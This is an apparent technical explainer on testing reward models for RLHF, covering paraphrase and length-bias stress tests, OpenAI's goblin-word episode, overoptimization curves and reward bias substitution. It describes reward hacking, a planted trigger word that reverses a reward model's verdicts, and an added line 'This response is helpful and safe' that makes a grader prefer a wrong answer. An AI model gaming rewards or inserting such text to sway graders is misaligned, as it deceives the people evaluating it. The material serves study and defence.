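Suppose the group's reward model prefers A's answer on 58% of 1,000 prompts. Because the reward model agrees with people 70% of the time, the group predicts a 70% chance that people prefer A's answer when the model does, and a 30% chance when it doesn't. The average prediction is 53%. On a random sample of the prompts, people prefer A's answer 50% of the time, but the average prediction is 52%. The predictions are 2 points too high on the sample, so the group subtracts 2 points from 53% and estimates that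 people prefer A's answer on 51% of all the prompts. Because the sample is random, the estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor, but it would not be valid if the group had handpicked interesting pairs.

The number of human ratings depends on how well the model predicts them. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a model, and let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Kim's variance equation can then be rearranged as:

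n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200, R² is 0.70 and the model rates 2,000 items, so the formula gives 65 human ratings. Additional model ratings help less and less, and n can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is only 0.1, the model hardly helps. With n* at 100, doubling the model's ratings from 200 to 400 then lowers the number of human ratings only from 95 to 92.

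The savings for the invented group would be small. If people prefer A and B about equally often, 70% agreement means a correlation of 0.4 between the reward model's choices and people's, so R² is only 0.16. To match the precision of 200 human labels (a margin of error of about 7 points), the group would need 174 labels. At a dollar per label, it would pay $2,088 instead of $2,400 across all 12 versions of the experiment. Even with a perfect reward model, the group would need 119 labels per version under the simple noise model, because the reward model can't predict the judges' random errors. The method saves much more when model ratings closely predict human ratings.

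If the model is unreliable on some kinds of items, people can rate more of those. Kim considers two categories of 500 items each, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, with 33 in the first category and 61 in the second. Rating the same share of both categories would take about 101. The reduction reaches 12.9% when the gap in R² is very large, but it's only about 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

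The group has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value. The method also treats human ratings as the gold standard and disagreement between people as noise, so it doesn't help when judges want different things. It corrects only the average, and the reward model's score for any single response stays as wrong as before. The method can therefore improve a comparison between A and B, but it can't make the reward model safer to train on.

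## Testing on changed inputs and for unintended preferences

A reward model with good average accuracy can still name the wrong winner. Suppose method B always writes longer answers than method A, and people prefer B's answer on 45% of prompts. The reward model favors long answers, so it is right on 90% of the prompts where B's answer is better but on only 65% of those where A's is better. Its accuracy is:

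0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.65 ≈ 0.76

It scores B's answer higher when it recognizes a better answer from B and also when it misjudges a better answer from A:

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.35 ≈ 0.60

B therefore appears to win on about 60% of prompts, although people prefer A overall.

The reward model that favors length meets two of the three conditions that the invented research group set. It is right 76% of the time, above the pass mark of 70% and well above the 45% for the rule "choose the longer answer". It fails the third because 90% and 65% are more than 10 points apart. That failure shows only that the errors favor B. B's answers might also sound more confident or contain more lists. The group would want to know which of these properties raises the score, because the same fault will return in any other comparison where the two sides differ in that property. To find out, researchers edit the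 responses and see how the scores change. Many of these tests need few human labels because the researcher knows the correct verdict in advance.

### Rewording that should not change the verdict

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. Most changes affect both responses equally, so any loss of style should cancel out.

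All ten leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%, and large models did no better than small ones. The test also exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box and the wrong solution always gives it under the heading "Answer". When the team swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some reward models had apparently scored well partly by recognizing the box.

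The changes also affected the ranking of reward models. Among the seven that output only a score, the most accurate one on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

An average over all 28 changes combines harmless edits with hostile ones, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code. For a study of ordinary chat answers, the effect of paraphrasing is more relevant than this average. The table shows both figures for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

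| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Average after all changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

A drop in accuracy understates how many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If paraphrasing turns 9% of verdicts from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points, but 13% of the verdicts have changed. Researchers can report both figures. Stability alone isn't a sign of quality, since a model whose verdicts didn't depend on the text would be perfectly stable.

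RewardBench 2 also contains surface clues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for simple features that predict a benchmark's labels. In the Focus domain, nine of the ten most predictive features were properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In Safety, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the label. The search found no such clue for precise instruction following. These results don't show that any reward model uses the clues, but a high score in Focus or Safety doesn't rule that out.

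*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the words to which a score is most sensitive, has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the verdict flips. Because the method searches for a flip, it can show that a paraphrase that changes the verdict exists, but not how often ordinary paraphrasing would change it.

The paper also tests added sentences. In one example, the researchers added a warning about misleading content to the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, and the note "This response is helpful and safe" to a wrong date. The reward model then scored the wrong date higher. A false warning makes an answer somewhat worse, so a lower score is reasonable, but the warning shouldn't outweigh a factual error. A third test covers sabotage, where someone plants a trigger word in the training data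 that later reverses the reward model's verdicts. Ordinary rewording would be unlikely to reveal such a trigger in a downloaded model.

### Other languages and unfamiliar text

Most reward models learn mainly from English. To build *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed prompts with serious errors or ideas specific to English, leaving about 2,870 pairs per language. They built a separate set of 800 pairs to test whether a reward model can recognize the better of two translations.

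LLM judges scored 3% lower on average in other languages than in English, and 6% lower at worst. Reward models that output only a score, and implicit ones from DPO, lost more than 8% on average and over 13% at worst. An average can hide a much larger loss in one language or category. URM-Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew, and its accuracy on easy chat pairs was about 21 points lower across the other languages than in English. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

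English scores predicted the multilingual ranking well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. A team that works in Hebrew could therefore use an English benchmark to shortlist reward models, but not to estimate their accuracy in Hebrew. Part of the loss may come from the translations, since Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised scores. They also compared each reward model's preferences on the same pair in different languages. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate overall than Llama 3 70B, but Llama's preferences were more consistent across languages.

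Translation can also help separate the problem of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) used a small OpenAssistant reward model trained to judge English summaries, and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

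| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. The team then inserted, deleted or replaced random words to vary how unfamiliar the text was. When responses were mildly altered, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Confidence also fell when the changes were heavy. Mild changes are more worrying for training because a policy moves away from familiar text gradually.

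Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. In this task the prompt contains the text to be summarized, so nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without reading the prompt. The reward model must have based many of its scores on the summaries alone. Other researchers can check for this by pairing each set of responses with the wrong prompt. If accuracy barely falls, the reward model is mostly scoring how the responses sound. The result comes from one small, old model and one task, so newer models may behave differently.

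LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores themselves, by combining the two scores in each pair into one number. Given one familiar pair and one pair with translated responses, the method identified the unfamiliar pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too weak to depend on. It also relies on the absolute level of the scores, which training on preference pairs doesn't keep consistent across prompts.

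### Pairs that differ in one feature

To find a steady preference for an irrelevant feature, researchers compare two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. Rewording both responses in the same way won't reveal such a preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested three general language models acting as judges and four reward models trained on Skywork's v0.2 data, including one built on Llama 3.1 8B, like the invented group's candidate.

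A rewrite always changes more than the intended feature. A language model that makes an answer longer may also fix its grammar or polish its tone. The team therefore rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again, and compared the two rewritten versions. The language model had rewritten both, so most side effects should cancel.

Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The team reported two figures:

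- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which its preference conflicts with the human majority.

A high skew can match what people prefer. The reward models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people often did too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance. People favored flattery about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, but LLM judges favored it 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing a reward model with an LLM judge could therefore fix one bias and introduce another.

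Some of these preferences may come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one response contained a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen, across the five features, was −0.12 for people but +0.36 for the reward model. With only 100 pairs per feature, each figure for a single model has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

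Developers who try to remove a bias can introduce the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2. For many school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. An older model ranked the padded version above the wrong answer much more often than it ranked the short correct version above it. Several newer models favored the short correct version instead, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The invented group therefore has to test for both a preference for long answers and a penalty on them.

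Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a reward model able to solve the task should rank the versions in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hesitant ≥ wrong but hesitant ≥ wrong and confident

All five models scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hesitant, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This is a serious defect for research on honesty, because training against such a reward model would teach a policy to hide its uncertainty.

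*HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a ready-made collection of such pairs that covers both general tricks and ones specific to professional fields. The paper reports that eight open reward models of various sizes and families remained vulnerable. Graders that score reasoning step by step need separate stress tests.

### Separating intended from unintended features

Testing one feature at a time is slow when there are many candidates. *SEAL* (Systematic Error Analysis for Value Alignment; Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) screens a long list at once. It divides features into targets, which the training data should teach, and spoilers, which a reward model may pick up by accident. The paper applies this method to HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Those two qualities were the targets, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and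 positive tone.

GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had. The researchers then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same:

score = prompt effect + Σ (β_f × feature f) + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. The prompt effect accounts for whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common. The coefficient β_f is the feature's "imprint".

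Revel and colleagues compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one trained with HH-RLHF and one without it. They measured the imprint of each feature, meaning how strongly the model rewarded it. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and 2.09 with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore worked largely as intended, but the model still rewarded eloquence, which was unintended. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless text would beat an otherwise identical harmful one with a probability of 89%, or 78% if the harmful text were also more eloquent.

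The reward model trained on HH-RLHF still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs in that dataset. On 8% of the pairs, it disagreed with the label but the model trained without these data agreed. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with that label. Some of those labels are probably mistakes. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share a bias, and the regression can't distinguish these explanations.

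Another test used a language model to change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect, and they raised the odds of a new error by just 12% to 13%.

SEAL's results depend on GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels, some of which changed when another language model did the labeling. The regression can also attribute the effect of an unlisted feature to a listed one. For example, if eloquent answers are usually longer and length isn't listed, it will attribute the effect of length to eloquence. SEAL is therefore better for identifying possible unintended preferences than for confirming them. Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature can be used to test the strongest candidates.

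### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A reward can also favor something that nobody would think to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

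The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Those responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was almost 80 times as common per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to audit the rewards. The audit compared the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

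This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The comparison also used outputs that the model happened to write. Those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing only the word and scoring the output again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test closer to this. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword "AI" and one without. One reward model in the study preferred the response with the keyword 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models more often preferred the one without it, which suggests the keyword itself didn't make the responses better.

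The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favored a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. Developers reused some of its outputs for fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

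OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

The audit might have found the cause months earlier. OpenAI already knew which words were suspicious by November, and comparing scores with and without them requires only stored training outputs. If the Nerdy reward was already in use then, running this comparison on every reward signal could have exposed it before GPT-5.5 started training.

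Researchers would have needed a broader check to catch the problem before anyone noticed a goblin. For each word, they could compare the average scores of responses to the same prompt that do and don't contain it. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 2,500 words by chance, so they would have to rank the words by effect size and read examples for those at the top. They could also track which words become more common during training, including under instructions the reward doesn't apply to. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably have missed the problem, because a single "little goblin" rarely makes an answer worse.

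### Searching for failures that nobody has listed

Language models can suggest features beyond single words that might influence a reward model's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a language model two responses and ask it why a reward model scored one higher. They then test each suggested feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes only if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

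For three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models on the results of such tests, and 38% to 48% of those models' explanations passed. Clumsy edits may have caused some failures, but a researcher who only reads high-scoring responses and guesses what they have in common will probably often be wrong.

A search can also start from the reward model's errors. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide a language model toward responses that the reward model misjudges, both acceptable responses that get low scores and bad responses that get high ones. No one has to name the features in advance, but the search needs a way to keep good responses good and bad ones bad, since otherwise a low score might be correct.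 Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check this.

They compared the search with random edits and with prompts based on a list of attributes. Those simpler methods could find bad responses that the reward model overrated, but did poorly at finding good responses that it underrated. Tests for reward hacking concentrate on overrated responses, but underrating a good response can also do harm, since training will steer the policy away from it.

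The researchers then retrained the reward models on the failures, which made the models 35% to 45% more robust on average to changes such as padding, repetition and misspelling. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but both drops are within the margin of error for 512 test pairs. Better test results don't guarantee safe training, however. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining a reward model on discovered behaviors did not prevent reward hacking.

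REFORM finds examples of failure but not their causes, so a person still has to work out what the examples have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang also acknowledge that the search can't find every failure. A reward model may therefore still have flaws even if the search finds none.

### Values that come from the base model

Some preferences are present before anyone trains the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. This covers all one-token answers, so the results don't depend on which answers a policy writes.

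To interpret the rankings, the team used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever. Two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest.

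The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words as answers. They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, which became small with about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. One published pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences.

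One-word answers are far from ordinary chat, although Christian and colleagues report that earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The study compares reward models with each other, not with people, so it can't establish which family is closer to human values. It also doesn't cover every kind of bias, and it mentions earlier research that found political bias in reward models but didn't identify its source.

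Researchers can easily miss these differences in an accuracy test, because few test pairs depend on a choice between freedom and love. The differences matter more in studies of moral advice, political neutrality or a model's own values. In such a study, the choice of base model for the reward model is part of the experimental design, and a result found with a Llama-based reward model needs to be repeated with one built on another model family.

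### Stress tests for the comparison of A and B

The invented group needs only a few of these tests. The most useful figure for its comparison is how much each change moves B's win rate. Scoring all 1,000 prompts again with the reward model takes little compute, and people need to check only a sample of the rewrites.

The group first has a language model paraphrase all the answers. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 verdicts change. If the changes favored neither method, chance would move B's win rate by at most about 2 points in 95% of cases. A drop from 60% to 55% would mean something in the original wording had favored B, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

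The group next tests the effect of length. B's answers are always longer, so the group creates pairs of equal length by having a language model shorten each of B's answers to the length of A's without dropping any content. The model then lengthens the shortened answers again, and the group compares both versions with A's. If B wins 60% of the time with the long versions and 48% with the short ones, length accounts for 12 percentage points, enough to reverse the result. Before calling this a bias, the group has people compare some of the long and short versions, since readers may also prefer the longer ones.

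The group repeats the procedure for any other feature that clearly differs between A's answers and B's, such as lists or expressions of doubt. Testing a feature that both methods use equally often is less urgent, because it rarely favors either method. If B's lead disappears when an irrelevant feature is removed, the reward model can't support the claim that people prefer B, and the group falls back on its plan to pay for human comparisons.

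## Trial optimization on the policy that will be trained

The stress tests use existing responses or edited versions of them. A policy in training keeps generating new ones, so anyone who plans to optimize against a reward model has to check it on the responses that optimization produces. A team that wants to use the same reward model for best-of-N sampling or RLHF needs this check, but the invented research group doesn't, because it only compares finished policies.

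### Low test error without low regret

A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the responses it ranks. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other language models. It ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. A second reward model, trained only on the policy's own responses, ranked 66% of those pairs and 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly. A benchmark built from other models' responses would have given a higher score to the reward model that was worse for this policy. In these experiments, reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own responses produced little improvement in the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

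Testing on the starting policy's own responses would have revealed this problem, but such a test can still miss rare errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that a low expected error doesn't in general guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable policy. A KL penalty doesn't remove this mismatch between error and regret.

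A reward model can have a small average error on a policy's own samples and still lead training to a policy that writes bad responses. Suppose a policy writes a certain bad response once in 10,000 samples. The reward model gives that response +5 instead of the correct −5, and scores every other response correctly, between −1 and 1. The average error on the policy's samples is only 10/10,000, or 0.001 points. A policy that always wrote the bad response would have a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2, from the starting policy. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty would be 0.46 points, but the bad response scores at least 4 points more than any other. Training that fully maximized the penalized score would therefore produce a policy that writes the bad response almost every time.

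### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project served as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against these models with best-of-N sampling or PPO. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold standard's score rose at first and later fell.

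The curves take a simple form when d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

best-of-N: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold standard's scores. The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger a makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

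If a reward model's errors were only independent random noise of the kind they analyze, quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but extra length might stop helping beyond a certain point. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, whatever their size.

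For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has the probability density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected responses gives:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This calculation assumes that no single response is common. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes examples where the exact KL divergence levels off. If the policy already writes the top-scoring response 10% of the time, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3, but the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000.

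The following table uses the best-of-N curve with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.3, and treats the bound as exact.

| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), or 1.67, which corresponds to N of about 43. Because the curve is flat near the peak, stopping at 16 would give a gain only 0.03 below the maximum, while continuing to 1,000 would give one 0.18 below it. The best-of-1,000 responses are still better than the starting policy's, so comparing them only with the starting policy's would not reveal that quality had passed its peak.

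The KL divergence at which best-of-N peaks can't serve as a limit for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve quality and to damage it. The two methods looked more alike when true quality was plotted against the reward model's score, although PPO reached a higher peak. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving quality at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Policy size also mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

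### What later studies added

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO when quality is measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. Correcting for length changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but it didn't stop the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

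The 2022 study also left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each amount of data, the study increased N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true quality. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fit almost equally well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992). Each tenfold increase in data therefore raises the peak by about the same amount as the previous one, or slightly less.

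In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the useful KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by at most log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-N sampling, that corresponds to about ten times as many samples. Doubling the preference data is therefore unlikely to let a team train much further. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

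None of these three studies based its curve on human ratings, so errors that the reward model shared with the gold standard could have hidden part of the decline. Gao and colleagues add that even human labels can differ from what people want. They also warn that their curves may not hold once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model. The curves show what kind of decline to look for, but finding the peak for a new reward model and policy requires a trial.

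### Scores that are too close together

A trial can also fail because almost nothing happens, since even a perfectly accurate reward model teaches slowly if it scores a policy's likely responses almost alike. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are. For one prompt, it is the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's average score. Suppose a policy writes four responses. One reward model scores them 3, 1, 1 and −1, and another scores them 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The ranking is the same, but the reward variance is 2 for the first model and 0.005 for the second. Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as:

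(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times larger. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100 without better separating good responses from bad ones, so the researchers put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
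|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66% | 0.630 |
| Trained half on those, half on UltraFeedback | 64% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 59% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM, the gold standard | 100% by definition | 0.256 |
| Copy of ArmoRM with compressed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

True quality in this experiment means ArmoRM's score, yet during the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with one of the less accurate reward models improved it more than training with ArmoRM itself. Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the set included the perfectly accurate copy with compressed scores. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94, but the experiment had too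 few reward models to establish a precise relationship.

High reward variance does not guarantee good training either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but true quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a team has to measure it on samples from the policy it will train.

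### When a correction moves a bias

Developers often respond to a known bias by correcting the reward model, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth and colleagues studied policies trained on the corrected scores. The reward model may still give higher scores to other features, such as a confident tone, and the policy can raise its score through those instead. The researchers call this reward bias substitution.

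They prove that no score computed on the test distribution can reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. This includes accuracy, win rates and the correlation between score and length, and it holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response. Their proof uses an example with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and real quality. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence and quality.

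Optimization changes the average of each feature according to its correlations with the features in the sum. If longer responses from the starting policy tend to be better, rewarding length also raises quality, so removing length from the sum lowers quality. If longer responses tend to be worse, removing length raises quality. With a KL penalty of β = 1, removing length changes average quality and average confidence each by minus that feature's correlation with length.

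The proof compares four starting policies that differ only in these correlations. The table uses β = 1 and sets one small correlation to 0.1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction succeeds |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but another feature shifts |
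| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test responses, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so every test score is the same too. Bias substitution includes any shift in another unwanted feature, up or down. Confidence falls in this example, but it would rise if its correlation with length were −0.5, again without changing any test score.

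The theorem depends on the test responses coming from a different source than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a researcher can weight each response in proportion to e^(score/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy mostly writes responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because few of them appear in the sample.

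Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then measure the average true quality and the average of every unwanted feature in both. This follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by changes in those averages. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which features to include.

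### The length penalty experiment

To see whether the problem occurs in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of response and ran each version with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, they also had the policy output the probability that its answer was right.

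| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
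| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

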